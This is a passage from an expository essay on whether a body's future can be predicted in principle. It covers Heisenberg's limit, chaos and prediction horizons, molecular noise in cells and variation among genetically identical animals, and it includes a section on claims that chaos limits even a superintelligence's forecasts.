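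The physicist Walter Elsasser took the argument further. He is best known for explaining how the Earth's molten core sustains its magnetic field. Rubin (1995) writes in *Walter M. Elsasser* that he also spent much of his last fifty years on a theory of organisms, which won little recognition. The first of his four books on it, *The Physical Foundation of Biology* (1958), draws on the theories of computers, information and atomic-scale measurement.

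The standard way for physicists to get around destructive measurement relies on all electrons being alike. A physicist who disturbs one electron by measuring it can prepare another in the same way and measure something else. After enough repetitions, she knows how electrons prepared that way behave. Elsasser argued that biologists cannot do this, because no two organisms are ever in the same state. *A form of logic suited for biology* gives his first principle as "ordered heterogeneity". Cells of the same kind look alike and do the same work, but their atoms can be arranged in so many ways that no arrangement is likely to occur twice. A stretch of DNA only 170 letters long already has more than 10^100 possible sequences, and the full state of a cell includes far more than its DNA.

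Doctors choose insulin doses every day using what they know from other people, even though nobody will ever find two women in exactly the same state. Gatherer's *Finite universe of discourse* (2008) concludes that later research does not support some of Elsasser's inferences, though it defends his view that biology has regularities which physics cannot supply, at least for now. Elsasser's argument rules out an exact copy of a person but leaves open how similar someone has to be to serve as a guide.

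### What physics forbids and what is only difficult

One limit on measurement will remain however good the instruments become. Werner Heisenberg published it in 1927:

Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx is the uncertainty in a particle's position, Δp is the uncertainty in its momentum (its mass times its velocity), and ħ is a constant of about 10^-34 joule-seconds. In a 1938 address included in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, Bohr traced such limits to the unavoidable interaction between an atom and the instrument that measures it. According to Strippoli and colleagues, Heisenberg went further and denied that an electron has an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. Bohm's theory restores these exact values but doesn't make predictions any more accurate.

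Heisenberg's limit matters less for heavier objects. If an instrument locates a water molecule to within a tenth of its width (0.03 nanometres), the molecule's speed must be uncertain by at least 60 metres a second, about a tenth of its typical speed. An insulin molecule is about 320 times heavier, so the same precision leaves an uncertainty of only 0.2 metres a second. If a red blood cell were located to within a nanometre, the limit would allow its speed to be known so precisely that the resulting error in its predicted position would take three minutes to reach the width of an atom. The limit is therefore irrelevant for anything the size of a cell, unless some process amplifies small errors into large ones.

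Most of what doctors can't find out about a patient is hidden by the practical limits of measurement, not by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. To see which genes a cell is using, biologists usually break it open and sequence its RNA, the working copies of its genes, so they can't see what the cell would have done next. A biopsy samples one spot at one moment, but a tumour may be different a centimetre away or a month later. Better techniques can reduce both problems. In 2022, researchers in Switzerland described Live-seq, which uses a very fine probe to draw a little fluid out of a cell for sequencing and usually leaves the cell alive.

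Strippoli and colleagues claim to have found a limit in principle that lies between these two kinds. They argue that no one could know the complete DNA sequence of a living cell with certainty without killing the cell. Extracting the DNA destroys the cell. Reading the DNA in place would require radiation with a wavelength of about 0.1 nanometres, and each photon of that radiation carries more than 10,000 electronvolts. With one photon for each of a billion letters, the cell would absorb about 10^-6 joules, which is 100,000 times the amount needed to kill it.

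By the same arithmetic, one such particle for each of the 7×10^27 atoms in a person comes to about 10^13 joules, the energy of an explosion of 2,700 tonnes of TNT. Locating an animal's atoms this way would certainly kill it, as Bohr argued. But microscopists can already locate a single glowing molecule much more precisely than the wavelength of its light, by finding the centre of the blurred spot it makes. Nobody has proposed a way to locate all of an animal's atoms without killing it, but such a method has not been proved impossible.

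The remaining option for the cell is to sequence its sister and assume that the two are the same. Cells make errors when they copy DNA, so Strippoli and colleagues put the uncertainty, in letters, at

U ≥ μs

where μ is the error rate per letter and s is the length of the genome. Human cells make between one error in 10^9 letters and one in 10^11, and a human cell has about 6×10^9 letters, which gives between 6 and 0.06 uncertain letters. With the lower figure, the sister cell is an exact copy about 94 times in 100. This is a real limit on certainty, and it can matter, because a single changed letter is enough to cause achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism. For an injection of insulin, which acts on billions of cells at once, a few wrong letters in one of them will not change the result.

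### How long a small error stays small

So some error in the starting state is unavoidable, and what it does to a forecast depends on how it grows. In a chaotic system the growth is exponential. After a time t, a small error δ has on average become

δ · e^(λt)

where λ is the error growth rate, which mathematicians call the largest Lyapunov exponent. Suppose the forecast is useless once its error reaches some tolerable size Δ. Setting δ · e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

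T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, measuring ten times more precisely, which makes δ ten times smaller, adds only (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount, however hard it is to achieve. The formula holds only while the error is small, and it assumes that the equations are exactly right.

Heninger (2023) works through an example with a simplified pinball machine. Three round disks stand in a triangle, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and a gap L of 5 centimetres to the next, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike its surface at points where the slope differs by an angle of at least d/R. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so their new directions differ by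 twice that angle. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

2L · d/R = 5d

apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the error at the start is the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, then after 12 bounces it is 5^12 times larger, or 2.4 centimetres. By then one ball might hit the middle of a disk that the other misses completely. Measuring the start ten times more precisely would buy about 1.4 more bounces.

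Heninger is also mistaken that Heisenberg's limit forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. For a steel pinball weighing about 80 grams and moving at about a metre a second, the limit would allow a starting error as small as roughly 6×10^-18 metres. The ball would then stay predictable for about 22 bounces. The width of an atom is still a sensible limit to use, because the rims of real disks are made of jittering atoms and are not smooth circles at any finer scale. The correction also changes very little, since making the starting error more than ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

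Solving the problem with quantum mechanics doesn't help either. The ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, starts out narrow and spreads at the same rate as the error in the classical calculation. If it starts out the width of an atom, it is centimetres wide after about a dozen bounces and soon covers the whole board. The calculation then gives only probabilities, as with the radium atom.

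### The paths of molecules

Molecules in a liquid are always in contact with their neighbours, and small errors in their predicted positions grow extremely fast. In 1997 Michael Braxenthaler, John Moult and colleagues simulated a fragment of protein in water, then shifted its atoms by between a ten-thousandth and a ten-billionth of a nanometre and ran the simulation again. Within one or two picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the new run differed from the original by about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. For the smallest shifts, the error grew exponentially at a rate of at least about 10 per picosecond. In simulations of simple liquids such as argon, errors grow more slowly, at a rate on the order of 1 per picosecond.

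These rates give an estimate of how soon the quantum limit makes a molecule's exact path unpredictable. If a water molecule is located to within 0.03 nanometres, and a forecast counts as useless once the error reaches the molecule's own width of 0.3 nanometres, the error has to grow tenfold. T is then 2.3/λ, or 2.3 picoseconds at the slower rate and 0.2 at the faster one. Even without collisions, the uncertainty in the molecule's speed would add an error of comparable size in that time. The exact paths are therefore lost within a few picoseconds, or a few thousand steps of the atom-by-atom simulation that Sanbonmatsu and others run.

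Better measurement would not make the calculation work even if Heisenberg's limit did not exist. The Planck length, 1.6×10^-35 metres, is the scale at which physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to break down. If someone knew every position to within that length, the forecast would still last only about 60 picoseconds at the slower rate of error growth. Following the molecules for the hour after the woman's injection would require starting positions with more than a million billion correct digits each.

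This refutes the third premise if "well enough" means well enough to follow every molecule. But a doctor wants to forecast blood sugar, and that forecast fails only if errors in the predicted paths of molecules keep growing until they affect organs and the whole body.

### The claim that chaos limits a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what even a machine with unlimited intelligence could predict. Every measurement has finite precision, every theory is reliable only under the conditions in which people have tested it, and every numerical method rounds its results. Heat and quantum effects add further errors at the smallest scales. A more intelligent machine can reduce some of these errors but not all, and in a chaotic system each reduction extends the forecast only logarithmically. In their standard example, the weather, simulations work well for a few days,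 but after about ten days the forecasts are worse than a guess based on the historical record for the same place.

They add, however, that the statistics of a fairly simple chaotic system may be predictable even when its course is not. For example, anyone can give the likely range of temperatures in Rome next July, though nobody can forecast the temperature on a given day. A superintelligence could be better than people at finding such statistics, or other patterns that people have missed. But some chaotic systems are "non-stationary", which means that their statistics drift unpredictably, and some are "multistable", which means that they settle into one of several kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. For these systems, even the likely range may be impossible to predict.

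The weather example suggests that beyond the prediction horizon, a doctor should rely on records of what happened to similar patients. These would predict the outcome better than a detailed simulation of the patient, as long as the statistics in the records are stable.

### Where living tissue is chaotic

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the best evidence, which comes from nerve cells. In one experiment on guinea pigs, researchers studied coupled neurons in the inferior olive, a part of the brainstem that helps coordinate movement. The neurons' combined activity was clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

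Another experiment, on the retinas of salamander larvae and people, shows how a tissue can pass from regular to chaotic behaviour. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, it doesn't have time to complete its response, and only every second response is the same. Above 12, the pattern repeats every four flashes. Above 15, it does not repeat at all, and people report that the light is flickering. Repeated doubling is a well-known route to chaos in physics, so this is stronger evidence of chaos than irregular activity alone would be.

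The evidence that the human brain as a whole is chaotic is mixed. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity are chaotic or just noisy. The evidence is much clearer for epileptic seizures, in which errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons* (2025) reports robust signs of chaos, using three separate measures, in a substantial share of more than 1,800 neurons recorded inside the brains of people doing a memory task. Such recordings are short and noisy, and randomness in them can look like chaos, so agreement between the measures is helpful but not conclusive.

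The formula converts these doubling times into the benefit of better measurement:

| System | Time for an error to double | Time gained by measuring ten times better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinball between three disks | 0.4 bounces | 1.4 bounces |
| Molecules in a simple liquid | 0.7 picoseconds | 2.3 picoseconds |
| Guinea pig neurons | 5 to 10 milliseconds | 17 to 33 milliseconds |
| Human brain during a seizure | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | 1 to 1.7 seconds |

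AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes from numbers like these that wherever a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. However, AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the time or may have stable statistics. A neurologist may therefore be able to say how often a patient on a certain drug is likely to have seizures, but be unable to predict a month ahead the minute when the next one will start.

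Heart muscle can also behave chaotically. In 1992 Alan Garfinkel and colleagues gave the drug ouabain to pieces of rabbit heart, which then beat irregularly. Each interval between beats depended on the previous ones in the way chaos theory predicts, although the intervals looked random. The researchers used this pattern to calculate when to apply small electrical pulses, which restored a regular beat.

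Ecosystems are harder to study, because irregular weather alone may cause irregular changes in a population. Elisa Benincà and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping a food web from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank, with constant light and temperature, and sampling it twice a week for more than 2,300 days. It contained bacteria, several kinds of algae and the small animals that eat them. Even so, the numbers of each species rose and fell by factors of hundreds or thousands. Errors grew over time for every species, and forecasts were useful for only 15 to 30 days. A regulator who wants to know how many engineered bacteria will be in a river on a given day next year would probably face a similar difficulty.

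### Where bodies correct errors

In much of the body, λ in the formula for error growth is negative, so errors shrink. Suppose a doctor's estimate of a healthy man's blood sugar is wrong by 20 milligrams per decilitre, and his body removes half of any deviation from its normal level every 30 minutes. After two hours, the wrong starting value adds only 1.25 milligrams per decilitre to the error in her forecast. The forecast is more accurate than her measurement because the man's liver and pancreas return his blood sugar towards normal. This correction is weak in the woman with diabetes, so her doctor needs to know much more about her starting state.

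Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) offers the transplanted heart as an example. Transplanting a heart cuts its nerves, which usually do not reconnect, but about 40,000 neurons in the heart itself keep it working, often for a decade or more. The heartbeat therefore recovers from a disturbance far larger than any measurement error. Garfinkel's experiments on rabbits show that heart muscle can also be chaotic, so a forecast about a heart depends on whether it is in a stable or a chaotic state, and a drug such as ouabain can move it from one to the other.

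Correction at one scale can also protect larger scales from chaos at smaller ones. The molecules in a blood vessel follow unpredictable paths, but the pressure on its wall is an average over so many of them that their individual variations cancel out. AI Impacts asks whether some level of the brain gives similar protection. If an intermediate level, such as the firing of single neurons, were not chaotic, the jostling of atoms would average out there and never affect behaviour. If every level were chaotic, an error the size of an atom could eventually change what a person does. Chaos and its absence both seem possible at every scale, so the answer may differ between parts of the brain. The same question applies to molecular noise in every other cell, where biologists can count the molecules.

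### Planning without exact forecasts

Critics reply that the argument from chaos does not show that a superintelligence could not achieve a great deal, since people live among the same chaotic systems and still plan successfully. Chaos would leave a superintelligence no better off than people only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns, and nobody has shown that they have. In biology they plainly have not, since even the simplest cell has dozens of genes whose function nobody knows. Heninger and Johnson don't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. AI Impacts writes that many things people do badly do not appear to be inherently unpredictable.

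People can often avoid the chaotic part of a problem. Heninger points out that professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce among the disks. They catch it on a flipper, hold it still, and aim at a ramp that returns it to the flipper. A drug developer can likewise choose a treatment whose effect depends on something the body holds steady.

People can sometimes control chaos that they can't avoid. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, is a standard example of chaos, but rapid vibration can hold it upright and motionless. According to AI Impacts, controlling chaos requires corrections that act on the same scale as the disturbances and arrive faster than the errors grow. The pulses to the rabbit heart met both conditions. If atomic errors in a brain grew to the scale of the whole brain, controlling it would take atom-sized inputs at the right places inside it, more than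 once a second.

These replies are right about usefulness. But avoiding or suppressing the chaos means choosing a different intervention, as with the automatic insulin pump, and the outcome of the original intervention still can't be predicted any further ahead than before.

### Influences that have not arrived yet

Even a perfect record of the woman's body this morning would leave out most of what decides whether her eyes and kidneys are healthy in twenty years. In eight years she may be hospitalized by a virus that doesn't exist yet, caught from someone who hasn't been born. Her diet will depend on prices, where she lives and whom she lives with. Heninger and Johnson mention outside forces as one of several sources of error, but over twenty years these forces are probably the largest source.

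Premise 3 already includes the surroundings, but they contain some of the hardest things to predict. Suppose she slips on an icy pavement and breaks her hip. To foresee that, the machine would have to forecast the weather on that street years ahead, but weather forecasts are useful for only about ten days. It would also have to predict her decision to go out and everything other people did that led to her being there at that moment. A forecast that depends on several systems in this way is usually reliable only for as long as the least predictable of them can be forecast.

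Researchers handle unpredictable outside influences by excluding them or by making the forecast conditional. Cells in a dish, or a volunteer eating weighed meals on a metabolic ward, encounter far fewer unpredictable events than a person at home. A conditional forecast describes what will happen if a patient keeps to a certain diet and avoids serious infection, and better computing and data can greatly improve it. But people who ask whether she will be free of complications in twenty years want to know what will actually happen, so someone must also estimate the probability that those conditions will hold.

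A forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. If a doctor tells a patient that she will have kidney damage at sixty, she may change how she eats and avoid the damage. A machine can sometimes allow for this by computing a forecast that will still be true after she hears it. If she is determined to prove any forecast she hears wrong, and is able to, no such forecast exists, and a forecast can be correct only if it is kept from her.

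## Chance in cells and in genetically identical organisms

According to premise 4, the laws of nature and the state of a body together fix a single outcome. Biologists cannot test this by putting a patient into exactly the same state twice, but some experiments come fairly close. Researchers have compared two copies of a gene inside one cell, two cells that have just separated, and genetically identical animals kept in the same cage.

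### Why cells with the same genes differ

A cell makes a protein in stages. The enzyme RNA polymerase has to bump into the gene and start copying it into messenger RNA. Ribosomes attach to the messenger RNA and build proteins from it until another enzyme destroys it, and each protein eventually breaks down too. All these steps depend on molecules meeting by chance. A human cell has only two copies of most genes, too few for the random waiting times to average out.

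The liver cell that makes and loses insulin receptors at rates a and b has n = a/b of them on average. If it makes and loses them one at a time at random moments, the actual number keeps drifting above and below n. If the events are independent, the numbers in a large group of such cells follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore √n, and the relative variation is

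√n / n = 1/√n

This comes to 32 per cent for ten molecules, 10 per cent for a hundred and 0.1 per cent for a million.

The rule is only approximate. One messenger RNA usually yields several proteins, so proteins arrive in bursts. If each messenger RNA gives ten proteins on average, the variation in a protein with a hundred copies rises from 10 to about 33 per cent, because far fewer independent events produced those copies. But the messenger RNA of several cell division genes in fission yeast varies less than the rule predicts, as Weidemann, Holehouse and colleagues report in *The minimal intrinsic stochasticity of constitutively expressed eukaryotic genes is sub-Poissonian* (2023). They explain this with a model in which the cell makes and destroys messenger RNA in several steps. The total time taken by several short random steps varies less than a single random wait of the same average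 length, so the amount of messenger RNA varies less too.

### Two colours in one bacterium

In 1970 the biologist Jacques Monod compared how molecules in a cell recognise each other to "a boolean algebra, like in computers". Longo (2017), in *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World*, objects that this picture leaves no essential role for chance in gene expression, although evidence of chance in these reactions goes back to the late 1950s. That evidence was indirect, because a cell that contains more of a protein than its neighbour may do so through chance at the gene or because it has more ribosomes.

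Elowitz and colleagues (2002), in *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell*, found a way to distinguish variation that affects a whole cell from variation that affects each gene separately. They put two genes for fluorescent proteins, one cyan and one yellow, into the chromosome of the bacterium *E. coli*. Both genes had the same control sequence and were the same distance from the point where the cell starts copying its DNA. A cell with many ribosomes should make more of both colours. If one cell makes more cyan and another makes more yellow, something must have affected the two genes separately.

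If c and y are the brightness of the two colours in a cell, each divided by its average over all cells, then

intrinsic noise² = average of (c − y)² / 2

extrinsic noise² = average of (c · y) − 1

Intrinsic noise is the difference in brightness between the two genes within a cell, and extrinsic noise is the variation they share. The squares of the two add up to the square of the total noise. The table gives some of the results, with noise as a percentage of average brightness.

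| Condition | Brightness | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genes fully on | 100 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| A repressor protein keeps the genes mostly off | 3 | 25 | 33 | 41 |
| The same strain, after a chemical disables the repressor | 100 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Genes fully on, gene recA deleted | 81 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 11.4 |

The noise was greatest when the genes were least active, which is consistent with the 1/√n rule. In that condition, the shared variation accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance. Measuring everything the two genes had in common could therefore reduce the spread from 41 per cent to about 25 per cent, but no further.

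The remaining 25 per cent may not be irreducible, because two genes in one cell share its ribosomes but not their exact surroundings. The last row of the table gives an example. RecA helps the cell restart DNA copying when it stalls, and Elowitz and colleagues suggest that a cell without it may temporarily have more copies of one part of its chromosome than of another. An observer who could count those copies could explain some of the "intrinsic" noise. The experiment shows that the cell's shared conditions don't fully determine how much protein a gene makes, but it doesn't show that the amount is undetermined.

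### How well a cell can correct the noise

Cells often use feedback, making less of a molecule when they have too much of it. If evolution could perfect such feedback, molecular noise would hardly matter when predicting a drug's effects. Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010), in *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, calculated how well the best possible feedback could work. They imagined a "control demon" that sets a molecule's production rate to keep its number as steady as possible. The demon can observe the controlled molecules only through signal molecules, which they cause the cell to make at random moments. The task is like judging the brightness of a flickering lamp by counting single particles of light. Counting for longer would help if the lamp were steady, but older counts are little help in judging a flickering lamp's current brightness.

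Let N₁ be the average number of controlled molecules, and N₂ the number of signal molecules that the cell makes during the average lifetime of one of them. The best the demon can do is

(relative variation)² ≥ (1/N₁) · 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4N₂/N₁))

With 100 controlled molecules and no feedback, the variation is 10 per cent. Perfect feedback reduces it to 7.9 per cent if the cell makes 100 signal molecules in that time, to 3.1 per cent if it makes 10,000, and to 1 per cent if it makes a million. When the number of signal molecules is large, the variation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, so reducing the variation tenfold takes 10,000 times as many signal molecules. If the signal passes through a chain of five steps, the cell needs at least 25 times as many molecules to suppress the variation equally well.

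The plasmid ColE1, a small ring of DNA that lives in bacteria, dies out in a cell line if a cell divides with too few copies of it. It limits its own copying with a short piece of RNA that the cell makes about ten times a second, or tens of thousands of times per cell cycle. However, most of the processes that researchers have measured in single cells vary a lot, according to Lestas and colleagues.

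The formula has exceptions. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Coupled Reaction Networks for Noise Suppression*, point out that it assumes separate reactions make and destroy the controlled molecule and its controller, so it may not hold where one reaction changes the numbers of both. Some plasmids also partly avoid indirect signals, because their copies bind to one another and so block their own copying. But according to Lestas and colleagues, most of these plasmids have other control systems that work through gene expression, and those systems lose information as other signals do. Precision also has other drawbacks. Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, show that for feedback networks in general, a cell can't keep reducing its internal noise without responding more weakly or more slowly to outside signals. A drug is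 one such signal, so a cell that kept its molecules very steady might also be less sensitive to treatment.

These limits apply to what a cell can do with its own molecules. A researcher with a microscope may be able to count proteins that the cell can only measure approximately, but the count goes out of date as the number changes.

### A death signal and a pair of sisters

TRAIL is a protein that triggers cells to destroy themselves, and drug developers have tried it against cancer because it tends to spare healthy cells. When researchers add it to a dish of genetically identical tumour cells, some die and some live. If the survivors multiply and receive a second dose, again only a fraction die, so the survivors were not resistant mutants. The time of death also varies widely, from as early as 40 minutes after the dose to as late as 8 to 12 hours, according to *Fractional killing arises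 from cell-to-cell variability in overcoming a caspase activity threshold* (2015).

Spencer, Gaudet and Albeck (2009), in *Non-genetic origins of cell-to-cell variability in TRAIL-induced apoptosis*, filmed human cells before and after adding TRAIL, so they knew which cells were sisters and how long ago each pair had separated. When they also blocked the production of new proteins, newly separated sisters died at almost the same time, while unrelated cells in the same dish did not. The longer the sisters had been apart before the dose, the less similar their times of death were, and within one or two further divisions these were no more similar than those of any two cells in the dish.

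Newly separated sister cells have nearly the same proteins, and they die almost simultaneously when exposed to TRAIL. This shows that the process is largely deterministic once TRAIL arrives, and that the time of death depends mostly on the proteins already in the cell. As each sister makes new proteins in the hours after division, random variation makes the two less alike. According to *Modeling Dynamics of Cell-to-Cell Variability in TRAIL-Induced Apoptosis Explains Fractional Killing*, a cell's sensitivity to TRAIL fluctuates over about a dozen hours.

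How predictable a cell's fate is therefore depends on when the prediction is made. A researcher who measured the right proteins just before the dose could predict fairly well when a cell would die. She wouldn't need to measure all of them, since *Mitochondrial levels determine variability in cell death by modulating apoptotic gene expression* (2018) reports that a cell's amount of mitochondria, the structures that supply its energy, is a good marker of its sensitivity. The same measurements made three days before the dose would be nearly useless, because the random events that determine the protein levels at the time of the dose would not have happened yet. Most of these experiments also blocked protein production during treatment, which a doctor would not do. Without the block, new random variation also arises after the dose.

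Hanin asked how microscopic chance could reappear at the level of a patient, and cancer treatment is one example. A gram of tumour contains up to a billion cells. Suppose treatment leaves each of a billion cells, independently, a one in a billion chance of surviving. The expected number of survivors is one, and the probability that there are none is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. If a single survivor can regrow the tumour, two patients with the same tumour and the same treatment can have opposite outcomes because one cell survived in one patient and none survived in the other.

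### Animals with the same genes and the same cages

Klaus Gärtner, a German specialist in laboratory animals, tried for more than twenty years to make laboratory rats and mice uniform by using inbred strains, whose members are genetically almost identical, and giving them the same food and housing. *Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing* reports that neither step narrowed the range of variation much, and that moving animals into the wild did not widen it. Gärtner attributed 20 to 30 per cent of the range in body weight among inbred mice to the environment after birth. He could not explain the remaining 70 to 80 per cent, which he called "the third component". A 2025 comparison, *Shortcoming of the Mouse Model of Postoperative Ileus*, found that the small intestines of inbred mice vary in length about as much as those of mice with mixed ancestry.

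Gärtner also split mouse embryos at the eight-cell stage and gave the halves to different surrogate mothers, as Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024) describe in *What makes each of us unique?*. In 1981 he and Baunack reported in *Nature* that such artificial twins resembled each other more than ordinary littermates of the same inbred strain did, although the littermates also had the same genes. Part of the difference between littermates must therefore arise before the split, in the egg or its first three divisions.

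Experiments on mice don't establish the claim in *Variability of test parameters from mice of different age groups* (2025) that random noise in cells gives identical mice "an intrinsic variance that cannot be reduced". *The rearing environment persistently modulates mouse phenotypes* (2022) compared genetically similar mice from several breeding facilities and found marked differences in body weight, which persisted after all the mice moved to the same laboratory. Standard cages can evidently differ in important ways that nobody has identified. Two mice in one cage may also have different experiences, for example if one pushes the other away from the food.

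Genetically identical animals can respond differently to the same change of diet. *Changes in Gene Expression Foreshadow Diet-Induced Obesity in Genetically Identical Mice* reports on 219 males of one inbred strain that spent four weeks on a high-fat diet. At the end they weighed between 24 and 37 grams, and the fattest had about four times as much fat as the leanest. But the activity of certain genes in small samples of fat tissue taken before the diet correlated with how fat each mouse later became.

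Female marbled crayfish reproduce without males, and their young are clones. In 2008 Günter Vogt and colleagues described crayfish that they had raised from single batches of eggs under the same laboratory conditions. Each of several hundred animals had a unique pattern of marbling. Some grew to about twenty times the weight of others from the same batch, and lifespans ranged from 437 to 910 days. The researchers think that behaviour amplifies some of these differences. For example, a crayfish that happens to be slightly larger may win more food and grow faster still.

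Genetically identical *Caenorhabditis elegans* roundworms usually live for two to three weeks, but in a single dish some die within ten days and others survive for more than thirty. In 2005 Shane Rea and colleagues gave young adult worms a short heat shock. The worms carried a fluorescent protein that lit up when a heat-shock gene became active, and its brightness the next day predicted up to a fourfold difference in their remaining lifespan. In 2011 Zachary Pincus and colleagues found that the activity of single small RNA molecules early in adult life could account for up to 47 per cent of the variation in lifespan. Even explaining 47 per cent of the variance narrows a forecast only modestly. If lifespans have a standard deviation of four days, the remaining standard deviation is 4 × √0.53, or about 2.9 days.

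Chance may have played a part in an outcome even when an early marker predicts it, because the chance event may have come before the marker. Leao and colleagues describe a case in fruit flies. A group of nerve cells in the fly's visual system grows towards one of two targets, and each cell's path depends on a random process during development. Flies with the same genes end up with between 22 and 68 of these cells, and the left and right halves of a brain often differ. The degree of asymmetry predicts how well a fly steers towards an object, and this ability stays the same over time. When researchers bred from the flies with the most extreme behaviour, the offspring still showed the full range of behaviour. Someone who scans an adult fly's brain can therefore predict its steering, but nobody could have predicted it from the fly's genes and environment.

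### The virus that seemed to toss a coin

When the virus lambda infects *E. coli*, it either multiplies and bursts the cell or inserts its DNA into the cell's chromosome and lies dormant. Both outcomes can occur among identical cells in the same dish. In 1998 Adam Arkin, John Ross and Harley McAdams published a detailed model in which random timing in the activity of a few viral genes determined the outcome. Lambda became a standard example of molecular noise controlling a cell's fate.

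Ten years later François St-Pierre and Drew Endy sorted the bacteria by size before infecting them. A cell with twice the volume was four to five times less likely to end up with a dormant virus, so some of what had looked like randomness during infection came from a difference that existed beforehand. Suppose half the cells in a dish are small and have an 82 per cent chance of ending up with a dormant virus, while the rest are twice as large and have an 18 per cent chance. Someone guessing one cell's fate would be right half the time without knowing its size, and 82 per cent of the time if they knew it.

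Lanying Zeng and colleagues looked more closely in 2010. They attached fluorescent labels to the viruses, so that they could count how many had infected each cell and see where each one had attached. Their results fit a simple rule. Each virus goes one way or the other separately, and the cell survives with a dormant virus only if all of them take the dormant path. If m viruses infect a cell and each has a probability p of taking that path, then

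probability of dormancy = p^m

Each virus's probability of a dormant result, p, rises with the number of viruses per unit of cell volume, which explains why cell size mattered. If three viruses infect a cell, each with p = 0.8, and the cell becomes dormant only when all three give that result, its chance of dormancy is 51 per cent. The outcome would look like a coin toss to a researcher who knew only that chance, although the rule for combining the three results is deterministic.

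The variation in p itself remained after these measurements. Two viruses in cells of the same size, with the same number of other viruses, could still have different outcomes. Further measurements might explain some of this variation too, so lambda gives us a reason not to call variation irreducible just because nobody has explained it yet. But it doesn't show that measurements will eventually explain all of it.

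### Whether molecular noise is chance all the way down

Physics suggests that some of the noise will remain. Whether RNA polymerase reaches a gene now or in ten minutes depends on its path through colliding molecules. Errors in predicting such paths grow so quickly that even predictions based on measurements as precise as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows would fail within picoseconds. In 2014 the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips calculated that in water, the quantum uncertainty in a molecule's position becomes as large as the molecule itself after about one collision. On their view, the apparently ordinary randomness of molecules in a liquid is quantum randomness amplified by collisions.

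Nobody bound by physical law can therefore predict the exact minute at which a gene will next become active, unless something in the cell controls the timing. Conditions that last longer than the jostling, such as the size of the cell, the number of its ribosomes or the wiring of a fly's brain, can still be measured. So the noise in a cell is partly irreducible and partly unmeasured, and the share of each depends on how far ahead one is forecasting. The shares for a whole animal are unknown, because nobody has traced a trait such as the size of a crayfish back through development to particular molecular events.

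Radioactive decay is a more direct source of chance. A 70-kilogram person contains about 140 grams of potassium, which nerves and muscles need to work. About one potassium atom in 8,500 is potassium-40, a radioactive form with a half-life of 1.25 billion years, and about 4,400 of these atoms decay in the body every second. In nine out of ten decays, the nucleus emits a fast electron that travels up to a few millimetres through tissue. The electron can break a strand of DNA directly or split water molecules into fragments that damage the DNA.

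UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, puts the dose from potassium-40, the radioactive potassium naturally in the body, at about 0.17 millisieverts a year. A dose of one gray (1,000 millisieverts for this kind of radiation) causes about 40 breaks through both strands of the DNA in each cell. At that rate, potassium-40 causes a double-strand break in a given cell about once in 150 years, and roughly a thousand per second in the whole body. Ordinary chemistry inside cells causes far more, and cells repair nearly all of them. Occasionally, a faulty repair changes a gene that controls growth. The cell's descendants inherit the change, so a single decay can in principle start a tumour.

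The International Commission on Radiological Protection estimates the risk of cancer at 5.5 per cent per sievert. Eighty years of exposure to potassium-40 adds up to 0.0136 sieverts, which gives a risk of about 1 in 1,300. This estimate assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Radiation scientists dispute this assumption, and some think that cells repair the damage from such low doses so well that the true risk is much smaller.

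On the same assumptions, twenty years of this radiation would give the woman with diabetes a cancer risk of about 1 in 5,000. A forecast that she will not get cancer in that time may therefore be wrong about once in 5,000 cases, however much the forecaster knows, which is far too often for anyone who needs an error rate of one in a million. The risk for a single day is less than one in ten million. Feeding her potassium without the radioactive form could in principle lower the risk, but carbon-14 in her tissues and cosmic rays would still damage her DNA.

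### Hidden causes that nobody can use

On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, no prior fact determines when a potassium atom decays. Longo calls the claim that such events have no cause audacious, and notes that Einstein, de Broglie and Bohm rejected it. If they were right, premise 4 could be true.

As with the radium atom, this would not help a predictor. In Bohm's theory, measuring a particle's position also changes the wave that guides it. In 1992 Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì showed that under this theory, if particles started out with the usual statistical spread, any measurement leaves an observer with exactly the uncertainty that ordinary quantum mechanics prescribes. The physicist Antony Valentini has studied what would happen if some particles had started with a different spread. People could then predict more than quantum mechanics allows and send signals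 faster than light, but no experiment has found such particles.

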